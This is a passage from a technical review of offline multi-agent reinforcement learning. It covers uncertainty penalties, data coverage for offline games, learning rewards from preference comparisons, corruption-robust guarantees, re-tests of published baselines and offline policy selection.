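| | Expert | 106.0 | 75.2 | 85.4 |

On HalfCheetah, both world-model methods again did better with random data than with expert data. On expert data from Hopper and Walker, cloning outperformed both.

The same work proposes an offline estimate of regret, which would help someone who has only logged data and can't test policies. On Walker, the estimate and the true regret both fell as the dataset grew, then levelled off at about half a million samples. But the estimate relies on the return that the model itself predicts, so a policy that exploits the model would appear to have low regret. This makes the estimate least trustworthy for the policies that are most important to detect.

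### Removing the uncertainty penalty

Of these four methods, only MOMA-PPO was tested without its uncertainty penalty. Barde and colleagues found that a separate penalty on reward disagreement was unnecessary, because the combined measure already includes it. Removing either the combined penalty or the rule that stops doubtful trajectories early led to unsatisfactory performance. Without clipping, the predicted states grew too large within a few steps for the experiment to run. Barde and colleagues show the penalty results as learning curves over three seeds and give no final scores, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

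Sijia Li and colleagues compared weighted sampling with a reward penalty on medium data from three robots, and weighting gave 10% to 15% higher returns. They did not test LOGO without either method, so the gain from handling uncertainty at all is unknown. Xiong and colleagues tested only the staged refinement of the model. It raised returns on all four Walker datasets, but this doesn't show how much their policies exploit the model's remaining errors.

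A penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a single-agent experiment that replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. Methods that normally penalise model error failed completely in most environments, even though there was no model error left to penalise. Short trajectories may be the cause. If trajectories reach a state only at their last step, its value enters the critic's targets but training never corrects it, so the problem of uncorrected values remains even with a perfect model.

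MOMA-PPO did not show the single-agent failure. Its scores rose on all eight Ant datasets when the true simulator replaced the learned model, for example from 52 to 117 on fully observed random data, so errors in the model had been lowering its performance. The reason for the difference is unclear, because MOMA-PPO also relies on a learned value wherever a generated trajectory is cut short.

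## Competing players and rewards learned from comparisons

So far the agents have been teammates, and the log has included their reward at every step. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drops both assumptions. Each player has its own reward, which may conflict with the others', and the log contains only judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The learner has to infer the rewards before it can maximise them, and it also needs evidence about what an opponent could do.

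### What a record of a game must contain

In a *two-player zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number describes the outcome, which one player tries to raise and the other tries to lower. Doing well against the recorded opponent is not enough, because the next opponent may play differently. The usual goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, as with the Nash policies of a team. The *Nash gap* is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

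In a proof, Zhang and colleagues use two games like the following. The row player wants a high number and the column player wants a low one.

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In game 1, Up is always better for the row player and Left for the column player, so the equilibrium is (Up, Left). In game 2, it is (Down, Right). Suppose the log contains only these two joint actions. Both are worth 0.5 in both games, so the log looks the same whichever game produced it. If the learned strategies choose Up with probability $p$ and Left with probability $q$, the Nash gap is $1-(p+q)/2$ in game 1 and $(p+q)/2$ in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, however many records the log contains.

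In a game, a strategy is only as good as its result against the opponent's best reply, and the log may not contain that reply. A single agent does not have this problem if the log contains the best policy, because a cautious learner can then ignore unrecorded actions without missing a better one.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, identify the condition that the data must meet, now usually called *unilateral coverage*. The log must include every state and joint action that can arise when one player follows its equilibrium strategy and the other does anything. Cui and Du prove that no weaker condition is enough for every game. In their example, the log contains three of the four payoffs: 0.25 for (Up, Left), 0.5 for (Up, Right) and 0.75 for (Down, Right). If the missing payoff is 0, the equilibrium is (Up, Left), and if it is 1, the equilibrium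 is (Down, Right). Because the log is the same in both cases, no learner can guarantee a gap below 0.25.

Unilateral coverage can still require only a small fraction of the joint actions. With five players, three actions each and an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, it requires 11 of the 243 joint actions in a state: the equilibrium and the ten that differ from it in one player's action. If the equilibrium mixes all actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, the log must contain every joint action. CFCQL's penalty also changes one agent's action at a time, but it starts from the recorded joint actions rather than the equilibrium.

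*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the condition circular, because one must already know the equilibrium to check it. Meeting the condition may also be of little help to a team. In the earlier game, two agents earn 5, 10 or 20 when both choose A, B or C, respectively. A log containing AA and every departure from it by one agent meets the condition for the equilibrium AA, but a learner that settles on AA earns 5 instead of the 20 available at CC.

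### Pessimism for each player

Cui and Du's algorithm keeps a low and a high estimate of every value:

$$\underline{Q} = \hat r + \hat P\,\underline{V} - b, \qquad \overline{Q} = \hat r + \hat P\,\overline{V} + b$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the rewards and transition probabilities estimated from the log. The margin $b$ shrinks with the square root of the number of records for that state and joint action. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, using values that are pessimistic for each player. It solves the game with the low values to find the maximising player's strategy, and the game with the high values to find the minimising player's.

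In the example with one missing payoff, suppose the other three are known exactly. The missing payoff is set to 0 in the low game and 1 in the high game. The maximising player then chooses Up, which guarantees a payoff of at least 0.25 whichever game is real, and the minimising player chooses Right, which keeps the payoff at or below 0.75. But the Nash gap of this pair is 0.5 in both games, so pessimism limits each player's loss without making up for the missing record.

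Under unilateral coverage, Cui and Du prove that the gap is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* S A B H^3}{n}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions, $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the size of the dataset. $C^*$ is the largest factor by which a one-player deviation from equilibrium produces some state and joint action more often than the data do. Halving the gap takes four times as much data.

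*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) obtained similar results at the same time for games whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The data then need to cover the features instead of each joint action. For example, if every payoff is known to be a sum of one number per player's action, the three recorded payoffs above determine the fourth, which is $0.25+0.75-0.5=0.5$. If this assumption is false, the learner will estimate the missing payoff incorrectly but with high confidence.

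Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, remove the margin $b$ altogether. Each player instead pays a cost for departing from a fixed reference policy, so that its best reply is

$$\pi_1(a_1|s)\;\propto\;\pi_1^{\text{ref}}(a_1|s)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a_2\sim\pi_2}\,Q(s,a_1,a_2)\big).$$

As in ICQ, an action that the reference policy never takes keeps zero probability. Chen and colleagues still need unilateral coverage, but their gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so halving it takes only twice as much data.

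However, that gap is measured in the game with the costs included. In game 1 above, with a reference policy that chooses each action half of the time and $\eta=1$, each player chooses their better action only 62% of the time in the exact solution, which has a gap of 0.38 in the original game. Raising $\eta$ to 10 lowers this gap to 0.007 but also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in $Q$. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) finds that solutions to such games stay close to equilibrium if the payoff estimates are accurate for one-player deviations. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that learners that imitate expert play in the original game need at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$.

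### Fitting rewards to comparisons

Zhang and colleagues assume that preferences follow the *Bradley–Terry model*. If a player's total rewards for two trajectories are $R(\tau)$ and $R(\tau')$, it prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)}+e^{R(\tau')}}.$$

A trajectory worth 2 beats one worth 1 in 73% of comparisons. The learner trains a network to predict the per-step rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable.

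Comparisons carry less information than rewards. In both games above, judges comparing (Up, Left) with (Down, Right) would choose either with equal probability, because the payoffs are equal. Zhang and colleagues prove that data containing only the equilibrium are insufficient here too, and that unilateral coverage is sufficient. The algorithm in their proof searches for the joint policy with the smallest pessimistic estimate of the Nash gap. This search takes too much computation in practice, and their experiments use a simpler method that the theorem does not cover.

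The comparisons also constrain only each trajectory's total reward. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 over three steps fit the preferences as well as 0, 0 and 3. Zhang and colleagues observed that learned rewards are often concentrated on a few steps. They also warn that a network may learn to recognise experts by an irrelevant habit. Suppose skilled warehouse robots always line up before they start work. A reward network can then predict most preferences correctly by rewarding lining up, and a team trained on that reward may keep lining up instead of making deliveries. A penalty on unseen actions, like CQL's, would not prevent this, because lining up is common in the log.

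Their first remedy smooths the rewards over time by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\text{Var}(\hat r)}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\big(\hat r_h-\hat r_{h+1}\big)^2$$

The sum is 9 for predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 3, and 0 for three rewards of 1, so training now prefers the even split. The second remedy penalises departures from the data. An imitation network estimates the recorded behaviour $\pi_b$, and the agents maximise

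$$\mathbb{E}\sum_h \Big(\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_h,\mathbf{a}_h)+\beta\ln\pi_b(s_h,\mathbf{a}_h)\Big),$$

where $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ adds up the agents' predicted rewards after rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

### Better rewards from worse players

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with VDN on Spread and three other tasks. In Reference, two agents must tell each other where to go, and in Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes. In Tag, the agents chase prey that follows a fixed policy, so none of the experiments has competing learners. They simulated the preferences from the true returns.

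The datasets mix four kinds of play: expert teams, partly trained teams, random teams, and teams of experts with one weaker member. The last kind stands for unilateral deviations. The table gives average true returns:

| Data | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds equally | −21.2 ± 0.5 | −18.9 ± 0.6 | 238.9 ± 3.5 |
| 50% expert, 25% one weaker member, 25% random | −21.0 ± 0.4 | −18.8 ± 0.6 | 221.8 ± 26.7 |
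| 75% expert, 25% random | −21.0 ± 0.5 | −18.8 ± 0.4 | 35.3 ± 55.2 |
| 100% expert | −21.0 ± 0.6 | −29.0 ± 2.9 | 3.4 ± 7.2 |

On Reference and Overcooked, expert data alone gave by far the worst results. Comparisons among experts show which of two good runs was slightly better, but not what a bad run looks like. In Reference, the reward network trained on them gave no useful signal. Rescaling may have made this worse by enlarging meaningless differences to the size of real ones. The penalty helps little because VDN learns from recorded transitions, and expert data contain few bad actions to penalise. But a multi-agent version of BCQ, which stays close to recorded actions, also scored only 1.1 on Overcooked's expert data, so the learned reward is probably the main cause.

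Comparing the second and third rows tests unilateral coverage, and only Overcooked shows a difference. The test isn't strict, because random teams can produce any joint action, so the third dataset already contains some deviations. The results support adding varied play to the data more clearly than they support the theorem's exact condition.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the strength of the penalty, using the first dataset. The last column removes the smoothing and keeps the standard $\beta$, which is 1 for Spread and Reference and 10 for the other two:

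| Task | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=100$ | No smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | −22.6 | −20.8 | −20.5 | −20.4 | −22.2 |
| Reference | −19.7 | −18.9 | −18.3 | −18.5 | −21.9 |
| Tag | 4.1 | 11.0 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 30.8 |
| Overcooked | 0.0 | 149.5 | 238.9 | 240.0 | 240.0 |

Without the penalty, teams in Overcooked scored 0 in every run. This looks like over-optimisation, but the published results do not include the learned reward those teams collected, so we can't tell whether it kept rising while the true return stayed at zero. Smoothing helped in Spread and Reference but slightly lowered the score in Tag. In Tag, the true reward arrives only at the moment of capture, so spreading it evenly over time is wrong.

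The penalty is also large compared with the rewards. Zhang and colleagues cut off $\beta\ln\pi_b$ at −10. At $\beta=10$, every action with an estimated probability below 37% gets the full −10, and at $\beta=100$ every action below 90% does. A single agent's rescaled reward typically varies by about 1, so at these settings the agents mainly learn to imitate the most common recorded action. In Overcooked, the reward network's step-by-step predictions had almost no correlation with the true rewards, yet the team scored 239. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network can assign reward to cooking a dish instead of serving it and still lead to good play. Another possibility is that the score came mostly from imitation. They didn't compare their method with plain imitation, which would help to separate the two explanations.

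The method also scaled badly with the number of agents. In Spread with four agents, its return per agent was −31.1, compared with −50.8 for random play. With seven agents, its return was −25.5, worse than the −23.6 for random play.

### Learning without a separate reward model

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, who also developed ComaDICE, skip the reward network. Their method uses the fact that a Q-function already implies a reward:

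$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q_{tot}(s,\mathbf{a})-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V_{tot}(s')$$

If $Q_{tot}$ is 20 now and $V_{tot}$ is 20 in the next state, the implied reward at $\gamma=0.99$ is $20-0.99\times20=0.2$. O-MAPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the Q-function directly to the comparisons. An extra term, $x-x^2/2$ for each implied reward $x$, keeps the rewards from growing without limit. The term is highest at $x=1$, so it also sets the overall reward level, which the comparisons don't determine.

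O-MAPL learns the state value $V_{tot}$, a soft maximum of $Q_{tot}$ over recorded behaviour, from recorded actions alone. It then trains the policies by weighted imitation, as in implicit Q-learning, using the team's $Q_{tot}-V_{tot}$ to set the weight for every agent.

Bui and colleagues compared O-MAPL with a two-phase method that first learns a reward and then trains OMIGA on it. Another baseline, IPL-VDN, also skips the reward network but adds up the agents' values without learned weights. On 19 StarCraft tasks, with labels based on which dataset a trajectory came from, the average win rates were:

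| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred trajectories | 25.8% |
| Reward network, then OMIGA | 24.4% |
| IPL-VDN | 32.5% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% |

The two-phase method did slightly worse on average than imitation and lost to it on nine tasks. For example, it won 49% of its battles on the corridor map, while imitation won 89%. O-MAPL beat imitation on all 19 tasks, although the published spreads are around 20 points on most of them. Most of O-MAPL's lead over the two-phase method also appears with IPL-VDN, so it probably comes from learning in a single phase. When GPT-4o, a language model, labelled the pairs instead, O-MAPL did better on 18 of the 19 tasks, and no human labelled any of the data in either case.

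Despite these results, O-MAPL's implied reward can contain the same mistakes as a separate reward network. If expert robots line up before work, a Q-function that values lining up fits the comparisons just as well. Labels based on the source dataset even encourage this, because the learner can fit them merely by recognising which team was playing. The last step limits the damage, since agents imitate recorded actions and never search for behaviour that scores higher. Like other methods that train each agent separately by weighted imitation, O-MAPL still fails in the game where AB and BA are equally good.

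*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies the same trade-off for single language models. It proves that *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a reward network, needs data covering every possible response. Using a reward network followed by online training needs coverage only near the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses with probability 0.5 each and never gives a third. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two. A policy with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 therefore has the same loss as one with 0.06, 0.04 and 0.9, although the second policy nearly always gives a response that no one has judged.

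O-MAPL avoids this particular failure because weighted imitation gives unseen actions no support. The reward network's advantage does not carry over easily to offline teams because, in Song and colleagues' analysis, it depends on sampling from the current policy. A language model can do this by generating text, but a warehouse team would need a simulator or a learned world model.

### Corrupted comparisons

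The work described so far assumes uncorrupted labels. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset and change a share $\epsilon < 1/2$ of the records in any way, including the trajectories. Their algorithms fit the rewards with methods that resist outliers, then choose the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap.

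The guarantee depends on coverage. If the clean data cover every direction in the space of features, the part of the gap caused by corruption is almost proportional to $\epsilon$. Under unilateral coverage, it grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% therefore makes this part about 100 times smaller with full coverage, but only 10 times smaller with unilateral coverage. More data of the same quality does not reduce it in either case. Nika and colleagues leave open whether any method can do better than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ under unilateral coverage.

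With full coverage, the theorem also requires a coverage constant to be at least five times $\epsilon$, so when coverage is thin, the corrupted share must be far below the limit of one half. The bound also contains a factor of at least $e^H$ for a game of $H$ steps. For 26 steps, the length of Zhang and colleagues' episodes in Spread, this factor is at least about $2\times10^{11}$, which makes the guarantee vacuous for any realistic share of corrupted records. The bound for unilateral coverage avoids this factor and grows with $H^{5/2}$.

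Searching all joint policies for the smallest gap is also infeasible in all but small games. Nika and colleagues therefore give a faster algorithm for a weaker goal, a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which players may coordinate through a shared random signal and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The dependence on $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ stays the same. In the game with AB and BA, a shared coin toss would let the agents alternate between the two solutions, but agents that act only on their own observations have no shared signal to coordinate them.

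Nika and colleagues did not run experiments. Their proofs assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the uncorrupted labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proofs do not cover a neural network that learns from honest comparisons to reward lining up, and no bound on the number of false labels would rule out this outcome.

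## Re-testing the published gains

Most of the scores in the earlier comparisons come from papers that propose a new method and report that it beats older ones. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) checked such claims by training simple methods on the datasets of earlier papers. On 35 of 47 datasets, a simple method matched or beat the best published result.

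### Four simple baselines

For StarCraft, Formanek and colleagues used two baselines, behaviour cloning and independent Q-learning with a CQL penalty. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns a critic from its own observations, without value decomposition or access to the full state. For continuous actions, they used MADDPG with a CQL penalty and independent DDPG with an imitation term. DDPG is the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, and in the independent version each agent's critic receives only the state and that agent's action.

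They trained every baseline with ten random seeds, for a fixed number of updates in each environment, and measured the return over 32 episodes at the end. Settings stayed the same within an environment, with one exception. MADDPG's penalty uses actions with added noise, and they chose the amount of noise separately for each robot because it affected the results. They copied the competitors' scores from the original papers and compared results with a two-sided t-test at the 5% level. Counting the outcomes in their tables gives this breakdown:

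| Source of the data | Datasets | Baseline better | No significant difference | Baseline worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMAR, cooperative navigation | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| OMAR, HalfCheetah | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| OMIGA, three robots | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| OMIGA, StarCraft | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| CFCQL, StarCraft | 16 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Almost half of the 35 successes are therefore statistical ties, which are more likely when results vary widely. On medium data from 6h_vs_8z, for example, independent Q-learning won 32% of its battles, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The best published method won 43%, which counts as a tie under the test.

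For the robots, the count also uses the better of two baselines on each dataset, but someone with only logged data would not know which one to choose. On Hopper's expert data, independent DDPG returned 3,553 and MADDPG returned 82, while on its medium-replay data, independent DDPG returned 231 and MADDPG returned 1,738.

Two of the 19 clear wins look doubtful. On medium-replay data from HalfCheetah, a baseline scored 719 and the best published method scored 59.5, on a scale where the expert policy should score 100. Formanek and colleagues describe these scores as relative to the average return in the dataset, whereas Pan and colleagues, who made the data, used the normalised score. If the baselines' scores are relative to the dataset average and the published scores are normalised, the results on medium and medium-replay data are not comparable. The mismatch would be hard to see on expert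 data, where the dataset average is close to the expert's return.

The re-test shows that many published gains were measured against weak baselines. It doesn't show that the newer methods are worse, because nobody re-ran them in the same code with the same care. The StarCraft baselines use recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier observations, and CFCQL might also score higher with such a network. Even against the new baseline, CFCQL kept a significant lead on medium data from three of its four StarCraft maps. On 2s3z, for example, it scored 40% to the baseline's 16%.

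Independent critics cannot represent how one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment, so datasets on which they match the best published method probably don't require much of this kind of coordination.

Formanek and colleagues could not obtain ICQ's four StarCraft datasets, OMAR's four, or 62 from a paper on decision transformers, which learn to predict actions from sequences of past behaviour. They also lacked the predator-prey and World data. CFCQL's clearest wins in the particle environments were on random and medium-replay data from those two tasks, so the re-test did not check them. Kim and Sycara fill part of this gap with their retuned TD3+BC, which beat CFCQL on random data from predator-prey.

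### One name for several algorithms

All five papers in the study compare their method with a multi-agent version of CQL and call it MACQL or something similar. The algorithms behind the name differ:

| Paper | Algorithm behind the name | Full code available |
|---|---|---|
| ICQ | CQL with value decomposition | No |
| OMAR | CQL with MADDPG | Only for continuous actions |
| Decision transformer | CQL with a mixing network | No |
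| CFCQL | CQL's penalty on the joint action | Yes |
| OMIGA | CQL with value decomposition and a limit on the policy | No |

To see whether the choice matters, Formanek and colleagues trained two plausible versions of "MACQL" on medium data from three StarCraft maps. MADDPG with CQL did better on 8m, where eight Marines fight eight, and QMIX with CQL did better on 5m_vs_6m. A new method could therefore beat "MACQL" on one map only because it was compared with the weaker version for that map.

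The implementation also matters in explaining MACQL's poor results in the CFCQL paper. On expert data from HalfCheetah, MACQL scored 50.1 in that paper, while MADDPG with a CQL penalty on its central critic scored 119.7 in the re-test. The re-tested version isn't identical to MACQL, since it lowers values near the current policies' actions, but its score suggests that penalising joint actions doesn't by itself ruin performance with two agents. The question remains open for StarCraft. Independent Q-learning with CQL won 60% of its battles on expert data from 6h_vs_8z, where MACQL had won none, but it penalises each agent's actions separately, so this result doesn't test a penalty on joint actions.

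The papers are hard to compare for other reasons too. They use 12 StarCraft maps in total, and no map appears in all five. OMIGA changed the robot tasks so that every agent sees the whole environment, and its 5m_vs_6m data don't work with the version of the game that Shao and colleagues used. Four papers report five seeds, and the fifth gives no number. None of the five controls for how much tuning of settings was done by running policies in the simulator.

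Many of the published gains were not statistically significant even in the original results. Formanek and colleagues applied their t-test to the scores printed in each paper and found that CFCQL significantly outperformed every competitor on 10 of 32 datasets, OMAR on 2 of 12 and OMIGA on 3 of 24.

### Stopping at 25,000 steps or at 50,000

The length of training can also decide which method wins. Formanek and colleagues trained behaviour cloning and QMIX+CQL on medium data from 8m, with ten seeds each. QMIX+CQL was ahead for the first half of training and would have won a comparison at 25,000 steps. Its performance then deteriorated, and by 50,000 steps behaviour cloning was ahead.

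This resembles the single-agent HalfCheetah case from 2019. The published curves for 8m plot only true returns, so they can't show whether QMIX's value estimates kept rising. Whether or not they did, further training on the learned objective made the team perform worse.

Finding the best point to stop training takes repeated battles against the real opponent. The training loss is no guide, because it can keep falling while the policy gets worse. Testing the critic on a held-out part of the log would show whether it memorises its training records, but not whether it overrates joint actions that appear nowhere in the log.

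The same study gives returns at the end of training and at the best evaluation during training, which shows how much such a check can be worth:

| Robot | Data | Method | End of training | Best evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 4 agents | Good | MADDPG with CQL | 103 | 1,191 |
| | | Independent DDPG with imitation | 267 | 978 |
| | Poor | MADDPG with CQL | −1,464 | 967 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | Good | Independent DDPG with imitation | 5,412 | 5,734 |

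Part of the difference is luck, because if performance stays flat and 20 evaluations have independent, normally distributed errors, the best one will on average be 1.9 standard deviations too high. The two columns also don't come from exactly the same evaluations, since the final return is higher than the listed maximum in 2 of the 18 robot results. But luck can't plausibly explain a fall from 967 to −1,464.

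Formanek and colleagues recommend fixing the length of training in advance for all methods in an environment, and never using test returns to influence a run. This makes comparisons fairer, but researchers still have to choose the length. On 8m, fixed lengths of 25,000 and 50,000 steps would both be fair but would give opposite rankings.

### Choosing a policy from the log alone

Stopping time is one of many settings to choose, along with penalty weight and imitation strength. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) defines *off-policy evaluation* as estimating a policy's value from data that another policy produced, and *offline policy selection* as picking the best of several policies from such data. Selection can tolerate some errors that evaluation can't, because an equal error in every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged.

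The most direct estimate is *importance sampling*, which multiplies each recorded return by its trajectory's weight and averages the results. The weight is the same ratio of new to recorded action probabilities that CODA avoids. If the agents choose independently given their observations, it is a product with one factor per agent and step. The estimate is right on average if the log covers everything the new team does, but a few trajectories can dominate it. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) shows that the estimate's squared error can grow exponentially with episode length, and *Off-Policy Multi-Agent Decomposed Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the number of agents.

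Suppose each agent chose between two actions with equal probability in the logged data, and its new policy picks one of them 60% of the time. The average squared importance weight is then $1.04$ per agent and step. Over 20 steps, it grows to 2.2 for one agent, 50 for five and 2,550 for ten. Dividing the number of trajectories by this figure roughly estimates the effective sample size, which for 1,000 trajectories is about 456 with one agent, 20 with five and less than one with ten.

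The estimate is much easier if only one agent changes. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) assumes that the teammates keep their recorded behaviour and don't react to the new policy. Their factors in the product then equal 1, so the estimate is only as hard as it would be for a single agent. This assumption suits a new robot joining an existing warehouse team, but not a team whose five robots all have new policies.

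Learned critics avoid the long product of weights, but they bring back extrapolation error and need tuning. Fitted Q-evaluation, for example, trains a critic for one fixed policy, and *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the settings of fitted Q-evaluation still require tuning in the environment. The paper proposes TOReL, a single-agent tuning method that uses only the logged data.

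For teams, one way to reduce the number of combinations is to summarise each agent's neighbours. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2022) treats the regions of a city as agents that may or may not offer a subsidy to ride-hailing drivers. In its estimator, a region's value depends on its own state and action and on the average state and action of its neighbours. The estimator combines a critic with an estimate of how often the new policy would reach each situation, and with enough data it is accurate if either part is.

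In simulations with 25 regions, the true values lay between 55 and 60. Without the neighbour averages, the estimator's mean squared error exceeded 1,000, a typical error of more than 31. An estimator that ignored the neighbours altogether also did worse than the one with the averages.

The conditions are favourable for evaluation because a fair coin toss set each region's subsidy in the simulated log, and the policies under evaluation simply subsidised the six to nine busiest regions. Averaging neighbours' actions also discards which neighbour took which action. If one of a robot's two neighbours is about to enter the same aisle as the robot and the other a different one, swapping the neighbours' actions leaves the average unchanged but determines whether there is a collision.

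A less demanding approach is to rank policies by their own critics' values. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried this for a fleet of buses that wait at stops to keep the gaps between them even. They trained policies under many settings and found a rank correlation of 0.67 between each critic's average value at the end of training and the policy's true return in a simulator. The five policies with the highest critic values left variations of 98 to 125 seconds in the gaps between buses, compared with 96 seconds for the best policy.

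The correlation comes partly from the difference between two distinct groups, one of which had learned almost nothing useful, so it is weaker evidence that the rule can rank good policies against each other. The critics here also underestimated the returns. If critics overestimate, the same rule would select the most inflated one, which in the five-agent example would easily be the exploding QMIX critic. Shen and colleagues suggest using the ranking to shortlist a few policies, then running those on different days and keeping the best, which requires a small amount of online testing.

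Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that single-agent papers already do such testing without reporting it. Their protocol treats the range of each setting as part of the method and keeps it the same on every dataset. They train 20 policies with settings from those ranges, repeatedly draw eight of them, and simulate choosing among the eight when each trial reveals the return of one episode. They then plot performance against the number of trials, so a user who can run ten trials can see what performance to expect. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) is stricter, describing tuning by online returns as contrary to the spirit of offline learning.

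### Shared datasets and later practice

The main change in the data has been the release of OG-MARL, a public collection of 88 datasets in one format. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Formanek, Beyers and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection and surveys 13 earlier papers. Most of those papers generated their own data, and only three reported how widely the returns in a dataset varied.

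Datasets with the same label, such as "medium", can differ in ways that affect results. Formanek, Beyers and colleagues took medium data for 5m_vs_6m from OG-MARL and from the CFCQL paper, and selected 4,992 trajectories from each so that the two sets had the same distribution of returns. Independent Q-learning with CQL still performed significantly differently on the two. They also found that distinct pairs of state and joint action made up 83% of all recorded pairs in OG-MARL's data, but 10% in CFCQL's.

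However, a high share does not guarantee good coverage. In a large environment, hardly any state occurs twice, so nearly every pair is distinct even if each state appears with only one joint action. On 2s3z, the good, medium and poor datasets in OG-MARL all score between 96% and 98%. The measure detects repetition but can't show whether the log contains the alternative joint actions a critic needs to compare.

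*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses OG-MARL as its example of an offline benchmark, but finds that many datasets come from hand-designed or fixed policies and may under-represent important coordination problems.

Evaluation practice has improved unevenly. The 16,384-run study and CODA's robot experiments used more than five seeds, but CODA and B3C still tuned settings case by case, and SPaCQL's comparison again relied on copied scores. The newer gains are therefore hard to interpret for the same reasons as the older ones.

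### Tasks that the log does not contain

Each of the 47 datasets in the re-test comes from the same task on which the trained team is then tested. The distribution shift is larger when a warehouse adds robots or moves its shelves. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) study this kind of shift in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using models whose agents choose actions one after another, as in Oryx. They trained on up to 28 tasks from four environments and tested on 34 others, which differed in features such as team size and layout.

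Models trained on several tasks scored on average 3.2 times as high on the unseen tasks as models trained on one task. The factor ranged from 1.3 in a food-gathering game to 5.4 in a simulated warehouse. More data from the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly improved it on new ones. Larger models performed better on both kinds of task, up to a size that depended on the environment.

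Hidaoui and colleagues conclude that offline learning generalises better than imitation. The table gives their average scores on unseen tasks, as a share of the return that an online learner achieved on each:

| Training objective | Warehouse | Food gathering | Connector | SMAX | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CQL | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
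| Behaviour cloning | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

In Connector, agents draw paths across a grid without blocking each other, and SMAX is a simplified version of StarCraft. In each environment, either Oryx or CQL, the two value-based methods, has the highest mean, but neither beats cloning in all four. Oryx falls well behind cloning on SMAX, and CQL does on food gathering and Connector, so a user would need to know in advance which method suits the task. The study also uses only three seeds and reports the best checkpoint from each training run, which means it again relies on the simulator to decide when to stop.

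Hidaoui and colleagues support the benefit of varied tasks with a bound. The loss on a new task is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L\,\min_i d(z_i, z_{\text{test}}),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the largest loss on any training task, $d$ measures the difference between two tasks, and $L$ limits how much a policy's return can change with that difference. Adding a task can only reduce the distance to the nearest one. But their suggested $d$ takes the largest difference over all states and actions. If moving one shelf changes the certain outcome of a single action, $d$ is at least 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$ with rewards between 0 and 1. With the value of $L$ from their proof, the bound is then far above 100, the highest possible return. The experiments are much better evidence for varied training than the bound is.

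### Logs from real systems

Simulators produced all 47 datasets in the re-test, all 88 in OG-MARL and all the data in the study of unseen tasks, so none of these benchmark results is based on logs from a real system.

Two of the studies above come closer. Shi and colleagues had data from a randomised experiment that a ride-hailing company ran in eight regions of a city. The data were confidential, so their published results use simulations fitted to the data.

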